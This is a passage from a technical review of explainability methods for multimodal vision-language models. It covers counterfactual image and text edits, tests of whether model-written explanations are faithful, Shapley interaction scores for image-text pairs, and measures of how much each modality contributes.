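where $E_T$ is the text encoder and a typical neutral text is "a photo of object". If the classifier says "private" for $z$ and "public" for $\hat{z}$, the combination is an explanation: without these things, the photograph would count as public. DeX keeps up to three varied explanations that balance a confident flip against a small change.

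It found at least one for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another, but these rates are less impressive given so many attempts per photograph. The edits are also large. The average cosine between the original and edited vectors was about 0.64, an angle of roughly 50 degrees. If both vectors in the subtraction have length 1, removing even an unrelated concept turns the photograph's vector by 45 degrees.

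Baia and Cavallaro tested whether random noise could flip the classifier's predictions as well as DeX does. Adding up to 200 random noise vectors flipped the prediction for 22% of photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. Counting only flips with a confidence of at least 0.7 reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. DeX's success rate stayed high under the same threshold, so the concepts have more effect than noise. A stricter control would subtract concepts absent from the photograph, such as "snowboard" from a picture of a passport, to test whether the concepts in the picture matter more than others.

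Leaving out the generator avoids its biases but also removes a check on realism, because $\hat{z}$ can't be viewed as an image and there may be no photograph with that vector. To support adding and subtracting concept vectors, Baia and Cavallaro show that the vector for two concepts written together resembles the sum of their separate vectors, with an average cosine of 0.61. They tested this only on text, and for subtracting words from images they rely on examples, in which removing "baby" also reduced the similarity to "one year old". An explanation that names "baby" may therefore involve several related concepts.

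The language models also introduce errors. A second tagging model, run on the same photographs, found only 75% to 77% of the concepts that appeared in DeX's explanations. One description correctly mentioned six people around a table, but the list of tags left them out, so DeX couldn't name people as the reason for the "private" label.

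## Counterfactual edits for models that answer in text

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier edits the image so that the predicted class changes. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a dog?" also has an opposite answer, but "Describe this picture" does not, and a model can describe one photograph in thousands of ways. Researchers must therefore define what counts as a different description before they can search for the smallest edit that produces one.

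### What counts as a different answer

For a classifier, a counterfactual edit is the smallest change to the input that flips the predicted class, and it can change pixels or words. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines it for edits in general, which may add to a number or replace a category. This definition is hard to apply to models that answer in free text because it doesn't settle which changes in the output should count. Requiring a particular new sentence is far too strict. If any new wording is enough, every paraphrase counts as a change.

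One solution is to ask only questions with a fixed list of answers and edit the input until the top answer changes. This test is clear, but it ignores everything else the model writes, as well as the size of the change in probability. On a yes/no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't.

For longer responses, the user can pick a fact, such as "there is a dog", and check whether the response still states it after the edit. This works for descriptions, but a description can leave out the dog without denying that it's there. If an edit adds a whale to the picture, a short description may mention only the whale, and this check will report a change even though the model would still find the dog if asked. Another language model usually judges whether a response states the fact, and it makes mistakes too.

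A threshold on semantic distance removes the need to choose which fact to check. Software converts both responses to vectors and reports a change if the vectors are far enough apart. However, a change of style may pass the threshold while a change from "on a lead" to "off the lead" may not, even when only the second matters to the user. One changed fact may barely move the vector for a 200-word description.

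The rule based on a chosen fact comes closest to the classifier's definition. Let $\varphi(Y)$ be 1 if the response $Y$ states the fact and 0 otherwise, and let

$$p_\varphi(x, q) = \Pr\big[\varphi(Y) = 1 \mid x, q\big]$$

be the probability that it does so for picture $x$ and prompt $q$. An edited pair $(x^*, q^*)$ is a counterfactual if $p_\varphi$ is above one half for the original pair and below one half for the edited one, and no cheaper realistic edit achieves this. The definition uses a probability because the model may respond differently each time. It turns the generative model into a two-class classifier whose classes the user has chosen, so it can explain one fact in a description but not the description as a whole.

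### A dog on a beach

A user gives a model a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks, "Is there a dog in the picture?" The model answers "Yes". The answer changes to "No" if an image editor paints sand over the dog, or if the user keeps the original photograph and replaces "dog" with "cat" in the question.

Both edits meet the condition, but the image edit is more informative because it suggests that the answer depended on the dog. The edited question asks about something else, and "No" is the right answer to it, so the change shows that the model uses the word "dog" but doesn't show what in the photograph led to "Yes". Editing a question reveals more when the right answer stays the same. If the model answered "No" to "Is there a dog in the photo?", its answer would depend on wording that shouldn't matter.

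It is also unclear which edit is smaller. Suppose the dog covers 12% of the pixels. The edit to the question replaces one word in seven, or 14%, so the image edit is smaller as a share of its input. But if the question had been "Looking carefully, is there a dog anywhere in the picture?", the same replacement would change only 10% of the words and would be the smaller edit. We could instead add the two kinds of change with a weight,

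$$\text{cost} = \text{share of pixels changed} + \lambda \times \text{words changed}.$$

The question edit is then cheaper whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.12, but neither the photograph nor the question tells us what $\lambda$ should be.

Another option is to count the concepts each edit changes. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) builds counterfactual images from step-by-step conceptual edits. By that measure, our two edits tie at one concept each, unless the dog's shadow is counted separately.

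Classifiers have a milder form of this problem because, with one modality, every edit is measured in the same units. Artelt and colleagues note that the right measure of an edit's size still depends on the use and has to be chosen with care. They also find that the smallest counterfactual edit is hard to compute for most types of classifier, except simple ones such as decision trees, and that existing methods usually return a valid edit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

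### Testing a model's own explanation

Edited pictures can also be used to test an explanation that the model has written. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this test, known as EDCT, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*.

The model answers a question about a photograph, then explains its answer in five or six sentences. A separate language model identifies the visual feature the explanation presents as decisive and writes an instruction to alter it. An image editor carries out the instruction, and the tested model answers and explains again. A language model then judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it. Each judgement is 0 or 1, and the consistency score is their product. The method allows one edit for every feature cited, but Ding and colleagues made only one edit per question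 in their experiments.

In one example, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s because of the cars. When the editor replaced them with cars from the late 1990s, the model answered "1990s" and cited a silver sports car, so the example scored 1. In another, a model answered "rugby" because of the oval ball. When the editor was instructed to replace it with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval, so the example scored 0.

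Ding and colleagues selected 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge. These are the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column:

| Model | New answer fits the edit | New explanation reflects it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
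| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead may depend on which model wrote the edits and judged the results. Its score was 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both but fell to 0.56 with Qwen3-235B, while changing the image editor moved it by at most 0.03. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the edit instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have favoured a model from its own family. They didn't rescore the other models with Qwen3-235B, so it is unclear whether Flash would still lead.

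The judge's prompt contains both answers, both explanations and the edit instruction, but not the edited picture. If the editor had failed to replace the rugby ball, the model would have described the ball correctly and still scored 0. The prompt also includes an instruction to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency, though the goalposts and players' kit could justify "rugby" whatever the shape of the ball.

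Even with a perfect editor and judge, a low score could mean either that the model's explanation was wrong, or that it was correct and the model relied on the ball's shape but failed to recognise the new shape.

In EDCT, the model's text is the explanation, and the edited picture tests it. EDCT doesn't search for the smallest change, and the test can be useful even if the answer stays the same. If we used the edited picture as the explanation instead, we would show the user both street scenes with the model's answers, and the user could see that changing the cars changed the model's answer about the decade. EDCT produces such pairs only for features mentioned in the model's text, so it can't find a cue that the text leaves out.

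### Checking the edits

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) fixed some of these weaknesses. Its software now locates the object to be edited and accepts an edit only if it changes more than 10% of the pixels in that region and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The software retries each failed edit once and drops those that fail again. About a fifth pass on the retry. The 30% limit is generous, since an edit that alters a quarter of the background can still pass.

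An unchanged answer can now pass the test too, if the remaining evidence supports it. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, so the model can keep calling it a car as long as it stops citing the headlights.

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, 160 from OK-VQA, 80 about driving scenes and 60 about spatial relations. With up to two successive edits per pair, six models scored between 0.44 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.60 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). On the spatial questions, no model scored above 0.43. Answers usually fitted the edits more often than explanations did, so models sometimes changed their answer but still cited a feature that the edit had removed.

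Two people scored a sample of the edits and agreed in 88 of 100 cases. The automatic score matched their shared verdict in 83 of those 88, which is good evidence that the judge applies the rules much as people would. The score still depends on which language model is used. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 or 0.61 with Qwen3-235B and 0.53 or 0.54 with GPT-5.2. Over five runs of the whole benchmark, Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.036, about as large as its lead over the runner-up.

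Ding and colleagues say that passing the test shows only that it found no inconsistency, and that failing it is evidence of a gap in faithfulness. But much of what looks like unfaithful explanation could be poor recognition of unusual pictures. In a side experiment, Qwen3-VL 8B counted the axles of vehicles correctly in 69% of the original pictures but only 34.5% of the edited ones. Asking the model directly whether the ball is round or oval, and scoring its explanation only when it answers correctly, would help separate unfaithful explanations from recognition errors.

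### Removing one object from thousands of pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a simpler edit. A vision-language model picks a small object, such as a backpack, and an image editor removes it. Software keeps the edited image only if at most 20% of the picture changed and at least half of the changed area lies on the object. Of 14,000 candidates, 5,307 passed.

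The questions have three or four fixed answers, so the experiment can measure a change without comparing free text. If $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit, the shift is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

With two possible answers, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 is a shift of 0.3, even though "yes" is still the top answer.

Faithful written explanations should mention the removed object more often when its removal causes a large shift. On everyday questions, the correlation between mention and shift averaged 0.30 across eight open models when they answered before explaining, and 0.20 when they reasoned step by step before answering. When the models had to decide whether a picture supported a sentence, the averages were 0.26 and 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so these explanations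 are a poor guide to which objects mattered.

The same models look much better under a different definition of change. If a failure counts only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation omits that object, every model scores between 0.86 and 0.96, because most removals leave the top answer unchanged.

The experiment also includes a control that any study with edited pictures could use. The editor received 500 pictures with an instruction to preserve their content. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, these edits flipped its top answer in 3.6% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object from the same pictures. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Removing the object clearly has an effect on average, but the content-preserving edits produced 38% and 58% as many flips, respectively, so a single flip is weak evidence that the missing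 object mattered.

### Editing the image and the text together

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for counterfactuals that may change both the image and the text. One diffusion model proposes image edits, and another replaces whole lines or sentences of the text. The method chooses among the proposals using the tested model's class scores, without gradients. It accepts an edited pair if the predicted class changes and stays changed after several rounds of adding noise to the image and removing it.

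The method ranks the accepted pairs by combining the normalised change in the image with a penalty for edited text. This gives image and text edits the common scale they lacked, but only because the researchers set the penalty. During the search, class scores influence which text edits are proposed and selected, but for image edits they influence only the selection. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect which pairs the search finds.

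The main tests used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a small classification layer in place of its text output. The search changed the prediction for every digit image paired with a text record and for 98.5% of chest X-rays paired with reports. To test whether the search found the evidence the classifier used, the researchers planted cues, such as a hospital marker burned into some X-rays, and trained the classifier to rely on them. The edited areas overlapped the planted image cues with an intersection over union of 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays.

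A joint search over image and text edits should penalize larger edits. In one example, a marker in the corner of an image caused the model to classify a 7 as a 0. Removing the marker restored the 7, and changing only the text had no effect. Changing both the image and the text produced an 8, but this larger edit obscures the simpler explanation that the marker caused the error.

Hasić and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial multimodal model, on 47 dermatology cases. Each case had five answer options, and the interface returned a probability for each option. The method works on a model that can write free text, but it has explained only the model's choices from a list.

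### Video

Work on realistic video counterfactuals also focuses on classifiers. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first frame of a video and uses a generator to produce a different continuation. The method adjusts the generator's starting noise until the result resembles the original video, then adjusts it further until the classifier outputs the chosen class.

The videos generated for the class "kicking" showed someone stepping backwards and contained no kicks. Many training videos of kicking showed a second person dodging, and the classifier had evidently learned to recognise the dodge. A heatmap over the person would not have shown which way they moved.

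The generated videos changed a facial-expression classifier's prediction 99% of the time. An adversarial attack changed it 100% of the time and stayed closer to the original, with a structural similarity of 0.99 compared with 0.81, but it added only meaningless noise. Measures of closeness therefore rank the wrong method higher here, as they can for still images.

*LD-ViCE* (2025) introduces a video method guided by the tested model. It reports that many earlier video methods generated their results from text prompts and used the tested model only afterwards, for evaluation. Such a video may look convincing without revealing much about the model's decision.

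*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) describes a deletion test for video models that answer in text. The test masks the boxes that a small model cites in support of its answer, then moves the masks elsewhere and compares the effects. Another version masks the named object in every frame, because a dog hidden in one frame is still visible in the next. Both versions hide evidence rather than show the user a realistic video with a different answer.

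### Editor errors, sampling noise and cost

An image editor can also limit which explanations a search finds. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how hard it was to produce unusual pictures, such as animals with a changed number of legs. The rejection rates are consistent with generators tending to produce familiar attributes and arrangements, though some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality. An editor can easily replace our dog with sand, but it may struggle to give the dog a fifth leg. A search would then find the features that are easy to edit and miss others that affect the model's answer just as much. Counterfactuals for classifiers are equally prone to this error, since they come from the same kinds of generator.

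Sampling noise is mostly a problem for generated text. A classifier normally returns the same scores for the same picture, but a generative model may pick different words each time. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.6 both before and after an edit, two single answers will differ 48% of the time even though the edit had no effect. Estimating that probability from 20 answers still leaves a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but a trivial change in the pixels can still alter an early word and therefore the rest of the response. The noise partly averages out over the 300 pairs in EDCT-Bench, but a user with one photograph can't average across pairs.

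Generating edited pictures and videos is slow even when the model being explained is a classifier. Wang and colleagues needed about two hours on a high-end graphics processor for a four-second video, and the joint search of Hasić and colleagues takes 45 to 71 seconds per input. A model that answers in free text must also answer repeatedly for each edit, and each answer must be judged. To explain one fact by trying 50 edits with 20 answers each, 1,000 responses must be generated and judged. A description that states ten facts could need ten such searches.

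## Formal analysis: what separate scores for image and text leave out

Hasić and colleagues searched for joint edits to the image and text, but attribution methods usually score each input separately and show a heatmap beside highlighted words. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on these separate explanations for multimodal models because they can't show how a model used its inputs together.

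### An ignored X-ray

In Agarwal's main example, a model receives a chest X-ray and a clinical report and concludes that the patient has pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it in the X-ray. The model relied on the phrase "common cold" in the report and ignored the X-ray. An image method nevertheless highlights regions of the lungs, and a text method highlights phrases such as "common cold" and "fatigue". Together, these results wrongly suggest that the model checked the reported symptoms against the X-ray.

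The example is illustrative, and Agarwal reports no measurements from such a model. Some existing scores would handle it correctly. Shapley values give zero to any input that never changes the output, a property that *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists as the dummy axiom. Exact Shapley values, computed for the patches and words together, would therefore be zero for every patch of the ignored X-ray. A bright heatmap could still appear if the method was unfaithful, or if the software scaled tiny errors up to full brightness.

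Agarwal also cites an experiment on vision-language models in which removing the image tokens that covered an object often hurt performance more than removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. This suggests Integrated Gradients ranked the tokens poorly. But the experiment doesn't test his main claim, because even a perfect ranking of image tokens wouldn't show how the model combined the image with the text.

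The argument is much stronger for a model that does use both inputs. Separate scores can correctly show that the image and the text both contributed without showing whether the model needed both, added up their evidence, or could have reached the same answer from either one.

### Three models with the same scores

Suppose three models all output 1 when the X-ray and the report both contain evidence of pneumonia, and 0 when neither does. When only one contains evidence, the AND model outputs 0, the SUM model 0.5 and the OR model 1.

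Let $v(I)$ be the output with only the image evidence present, $v(T)$ the output with only the text evidence, and $v(IT)$ the output with both. There are two orders in which to add the inputs, so the Shapley value of the image is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(IT) - v(T)\big].$$

The interaction is the part of the output that neither input produces alone:

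$$v(IT) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing).$$

| | AND | SUM | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the image only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with the text only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss from removing the image | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

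The Shapley values are identical because they divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. In the AND model, the image has no effect alone and receives half of the interaction, so its value is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. In the OR model, its effect alone is 1 and its half of the interaction is −0.5, so its value is again 0.5.

Any additive method must score the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 if its scores have to add up to the change in the output and interchangeable inputs have to get equal scores. Such scores therefore can't distinguish a model that needs both inputs from one for which either input is enough. A doctor would want to know which it is, because a misleading phrase in the report is enough to cause a false diagnosis with the OR model but not with the AND model. *MinShap* (2026) makes a related distinction between how much a feature contributes and whether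 it is redundant once the other features are known.

Occlusion scores aren't additive, and they do differ between the models. The interaction can be calculated from them. It equals the loss from removing the image plus the loss from removing the text, minus the loss from removing both, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for AND, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for SUM and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for OR. Four runs of each model are therefore enough to tell the three apart, given suitable stand-ins for the missing image and text. But occlusion scores are misleading when read one at a time, because both inputs score zero in the OR model even though removing both lowers its output by 1.

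Separate maps for image and text can still distinguish AND, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are present, from OR, where either input is enough. Suppose an additive method scores the image patches with the text intact, then scores the words with the image intact. Each map's total is the loss in output from removing that input. The two totals are 1 and 1 for AND, which add up to more than the whole output, and 0 and 0 for OR. Scaling each map to its own maximum hides these totals, as it does with heatmaps for single words. Even the totals don't show which word the model combined with which region.

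The same arithmetic applies when the two inputs are the Pomeranian's face and body in a single photograph, and an image classifier can recognise the breed from either. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three numerical features, $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$. At the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1, although setting $X_2$ to zero lowers $f$ by 2 and setting $X_1$ to zero lowers it by only 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues found strong interactions within sentences. In a film review saying that fans "won't be disappointed", an interaction involving the negation accounted for 78% of the change in a sentiment model's output.

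Heatmaps for image classifiers have always had this limitation. It is harder to overlook in visual question answering, because the task requires an interaction between text and image. A question such as "What colour is the ball?" usually can't be answered from the words or the picture alone.

### Agarwal's requirements

Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of multimodal models, which he calls modality influence, synergistic faithfulness and unified stability. Let $\mathcal{E}_m(x)$ be the explanation for modality $m$ of input $x$, and $x_{-m}$ the input with $m$ replaced by a baseline.

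Modality influence compares the change in the output with the change in the explanation:

$$\Delta f_m = |f(x) - f(x_{-m})|, \qquad \Delta \mathcal{E}_m = \lVert \mathcal{E}_m(x) - \mathcal{E}_m(x_{-m}) \rVert.$$

There must be constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ such that, for every input,

$$\Delta \mathcal{E}_m \ge \alpha_m\, \Delta f_m - \beta_m.$$

If the output drops sharply without the image, the image's scores must change noticeably too. Agarwal writes that this condition prevents an explanation from overstating or understating a modality's role, but a lower bound can prevent only understatement. When the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero and the right-hand side is at most zero, so any heatmap meets the condition, however bright it is. Some choices of constants also allow understatement. For an output between 0 and 1, setting both constants to 1 makes the right-hand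 side zero or less for every input, so even an empty heatmap meets the condition.

An upper bound would limit overstatement, but a tight one would rule out Shapley values. In the OR model, removing the image doesn't change the output but lowers the image's Shapley value from 0.5 to 0. Whoever sets the bound has to decide whether evidence counts as used when the model would give the same output without it.

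Agarwal's abstract describes a different condition, based on how removing one modality changes the explanation for another, that would distinguish the three models. Without the X-ray, the Shapley value of the text falls from 0.5 to 0 in the AND model, stays at 0.5 in the SUM model and rises to 1 in the OR model. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it compares a modality's explanation with and without that same modality.

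Synergistic faithfulness resembles the insertion and deletion tests. For each modality, $x^{\text{keep}}_m$ retains only the parts that the explanation highlights, and $x^{\text{remove}}_m$ removes only those parts. The other modalities stay intact. An explanation must satisfy both conditions for every modality:

$$|f(x) - f(x^{\text{keep}}_m)| \le \epsilon^{\text{keep}}_m, \qquad |f(x) - f(x^{\text{remove}}_m)| \ge \epsilon^{\text{remove}}_m.$$

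No explanation of the OR model can pass the test, because the text keeps the output at 1 whatever we remove from the image, and the image keeps it at 1 whatever we remove from the text. Nor can any explanation of the pneumonia model in Agarwal's example pass, because the model ignores the X-ray and removing parts of it doesn't change the output. An accurate explanation that highlights only "common cold" would therefore fail the test, even though this example is the motivation for it.

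Both failures seem fixable. The test could exempt a modality that the model ignores from the removal condition. For redundant evidence, it could remove the highlighted parts of both inputs at once, which lowers the OR model's output from 1 to 0. The test would also need a limit on how much an explanation may highlight, because with a removal threshold of 0.5, an explanation that highlights everything passes for both the AND and the SUM model.

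Unified stability limits how far an explanation may move when the input changes slightly. One condition covers changes that preserve the meaning of a modality and limits the effect on that modality's own explanation. Another limits the effect of a tiny change $\eta_m$ in one modality on the explanation for a different modality $n$:

$$\lVert \mathcal{E}_n(x_1, \dots, x_m + \eta_m, \dots, x_M) - \mathcal{E}_n(x) \rVert \le L_{n,m}\, \lVert \eta_m \rVert.$$

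Agarwal gives the example of a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle. A small change to the picture did not change the model's caption, but it changed the scores of the concepts meant to explain that caption, so that "memes" ranked above "puppy" and "labrador".

The condition is sensible for pixels, but the wording of a question cannot change by tiny amounts. Suppose the question about the photograph of the Pomeranian with the tennis ball changes from "Is there a dog?" to "Is there a ball?" Only one word differs and the answer is still "Yes", yet a correct heatmap should move from the dog to the ball. A small constant $L_{n,m}$ would rule out this move. A constant large enough to allow it could also allow an unjustified jump when "hound" replaces "dog", unless the vectors for those two words are very close together.

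Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a better measure in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, so one of their measures divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal vectors, instead of the change in the input. Replacing "dog" with "ball" would presumably change the internal vectors a great deal, so the heatmap could change too without being scored as unstable. Another measure uses the change in the output scores, which would work less well here because the answer is the same. They found no explanation method completely stable, but they tested only small classifiers for credit, bail and income data, so the values for heatmaps on multimodal models are unknown.

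An explanation can also meet all three requirements without showing whether the model combined its inputs. Agarwal defines the complete explanation as the collection of single-modality explanations, so it cannot include an interaction between modalities. The scores 0.5 and 0.5 meet the influence condition for both the AND and the SUM model, with $\alpha_m = 0.5$ and $\beta_m = 0$. Highlighting both inputs passes the faithfulness test, and the stability requirement is trivially met because each input is either present or absent.

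### Scores for pairs of inputs

Agarwal also calls for attribution methods that compute interactions explicitly. With many patches and words, the interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$ depends on which others are visible. For a set $S$ of other visible inputs, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all such sets:

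$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!}\; \Delta_{ij}(S),$$

where $N$ contains all $d$ inputs. With just one image and one text, the only possible $S$ is the empty set, and the index gives the +1, 0 and −1 of the three models. It also equals the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus its value when $j$ is always absent.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes such a score for every pair of an image patch and a word. The scores for the word "ball" form a heatmap of the regions that matter more, or less, when "ball" is in the question. The paper's formula includes a factor of one half, which splits each interaction between its two members, as in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). The AND model would score 0.5 by this formula. The paper's sampling formula omits the factor, so comparing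 interaction values requires knowing which version produced them.

Scoring pairs of words and image patches can reveal connections that separate scores miss. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show a picture and caption whose strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar". Separate image and text scores could have highlighted both the patch and "doll" without showing the interaction between them.

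Baniecki and colleagues also joined four photographs into one picture, wrote a caption naming between one and four objects, and measured how much of an explanation linked each name to the right photograph. With four objects, a random explanation scores 0.25. Two existing heatmap methods scored 0.28, ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37, and the pairwise versions of their method scored between 0.81 and 0.86. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one score per patch for the whole caption can't link names to photographs. A user of the older methods could compute a separate heatmap for each name, but Baniecki and colleagues didn't test that.

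### The cost of pairs

Exact computation needs about $2^d$ runs of the model, as it does for single Shapley values, so researchers sample. Wang and Wang divided pictures into 49 patches and drew 128 random sets per question. This took 70 seconds on a laptop with ViLT, a small model that they used to choose an answer from a list, and 17.5 seconds with 32 sets.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, a picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 link a patch to a token.

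CLIP encodes pictures and texts separately, so they could compare every masked picture with every masked caption using almost no extra computation. They used 2.1 million similarity scores per explanation, which require only about 1,450 masked pictures and 1,450 masked captions. A generative model processes the picture and the question together, so each combination requires its own run. At roughly 16 runs per second, the speed implied by Chen and colleagues' timings for LLaVA, 2.1 million runs would take about 36 hours.

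Another shortcut is to compute single scores first and examine only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 highest-scoring inputs. But this can discard the inputs with the most interesting interactions. Suppose a word has no effect alone but has an interaction of +1 with one region and −1 with another. Its Shapley value is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the filter would probably drop it.

### Reading an interaction

Wang and Wang note that a negative interaction may indicate either redundancy or conflict. The OR model shows redundancy. A model shows conflict if it outputs 0.5 with either input alone but 0 with both, because the two inputs contradict each other. Its interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −1, the same as the OR model's, even though the OR model gives the answer with full confidence when it has both inputs. A user therefore needs the outputs as well as the interaction to tell redundancy from conflict.

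The sign also doesn't show whether an interaction helped. When a model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?", Wang and Wang interpreted negative interactions over the white dog as useful because they reduced evidence for "Yes". When another model misdiagnosed a genetic syndrome, they interpreted negative interactions over the patient's eyes and mouth as the cause of the error. In both cases they already knew whether the answer was right, which someone using an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer doesn't know.

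Pair scores, like single scores, can be identical for models that combine cues differently. Suppose one model outputs 1 when at least two of three cues are present, say a word and two image regions, and 0 otherwise. A second model adds 1/3 for each cue present. In both models, every cue has a Shapley value of 1/3 and every pair has a Shapley interaction of 0. In the first model, a pair's interaction is +1 when the remaining cue is absent and −1 when it is present, and these average to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority function to criticise the Shapley interaction index. Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, distinguishes the two models because it gives each pair 1/3 in the first and 0 in the second.

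*Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several such indices, each of which follows from a different set of reasonable conditions. The indices can give different values even in simple cases. If three inputs together add an amount $c$ to the output, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $1.5c$, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair $c/3$. The result for a multimodal model therefore depends partly on which index the researcher chooses.

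Scores can also cover interactions among three or more inputs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a family of such scores, which reproduce the model's output exactly if they include every possible group. But 20 inputs have more than a million groups. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) instead divides the inputs into a few groups whose members interact and gives each group one score, which would be far easier to read than scores for thousands of pairs. For a question about the tennis ball, one group might contain the word "ball" and the patches that show it.

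Ease of reading matters because people find even single interactions difficult to understand. In the study behind *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly interpreted a heatmap of how two features, such as age and body weight, jointly affected a prediction. In *FINCH* (2025), all five machine-learning experts tested struggled with a view that separated interactions from single effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. Both tools displayed interactions between a few named features. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for computing interactions, warns that displays of larger groups could overload users and lead them to misread the model.

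*MultiViz* (2022) describes a suitable test for image and text. People with some knowledge of machine learning try to predict a model's output. Some see separate importance scores, and others see the same scores plus cross-modal interactions. Baniecki and colleagues cite the *MultiViz* user studies as evidence that people need pairwise interactions to understand complex multimodal models, but acknowledge that the usability of their own displays still needs study. Wang and Wang suggest that their heatmaps could help clinicians verify or override a model's reasoning, but also report no test with users.

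## Measurements of how much each modality contributes

A picture and a question can have thousands of pair scores, but a user may want a short summary such as "the model relied 70% on the question". This modality share is the fraction of the output credited to all of one input type. Unlike a heatmap, it covers the words as well as the picture. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute it, and tests with a known answer show that some are badly wrong.

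### Shapley values for patches and words together

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, divide the picture into patches and the text into tokens, and compute a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every piece in a single calculation. The target score might be the probability that a picture and caption match. They then add up absolute values within each modality:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

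Because the measure uses absolute values, a word counts the same whether it raises or lowers the output. Hiding a piece means turning an image patch black or replacing a word with a placeholder token. Estimating the values for $p$ pieces uses $2p+1$ masked inputs, or about 80 runs for an ordinary caption.

The study tested six image-text models of that period. For photographs with matching captions, the text share was 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT, and 57% to 64% for four versions of ALBEF. This variation between models was a new finding, since earlier studies had reported that all the models they tested favoured the same modality. The share also changed with the input. LXMERT's text share rose from 36% to 63% when random captions replaced the matching ones.

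An older measure, the Perceptual Score, is how far accuracy falls when the image or text is replaced with a random one. On question answering, LXMERT scored 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text. Parcalabescu and Frank reject the conclusion that LXMERT relies more on text, citing their own text share of 42%, but that figure comes from caption matching. On question answering, their text share was 51.5%, closer to the 56% implied by the two Perceptual Scores. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different tasks.

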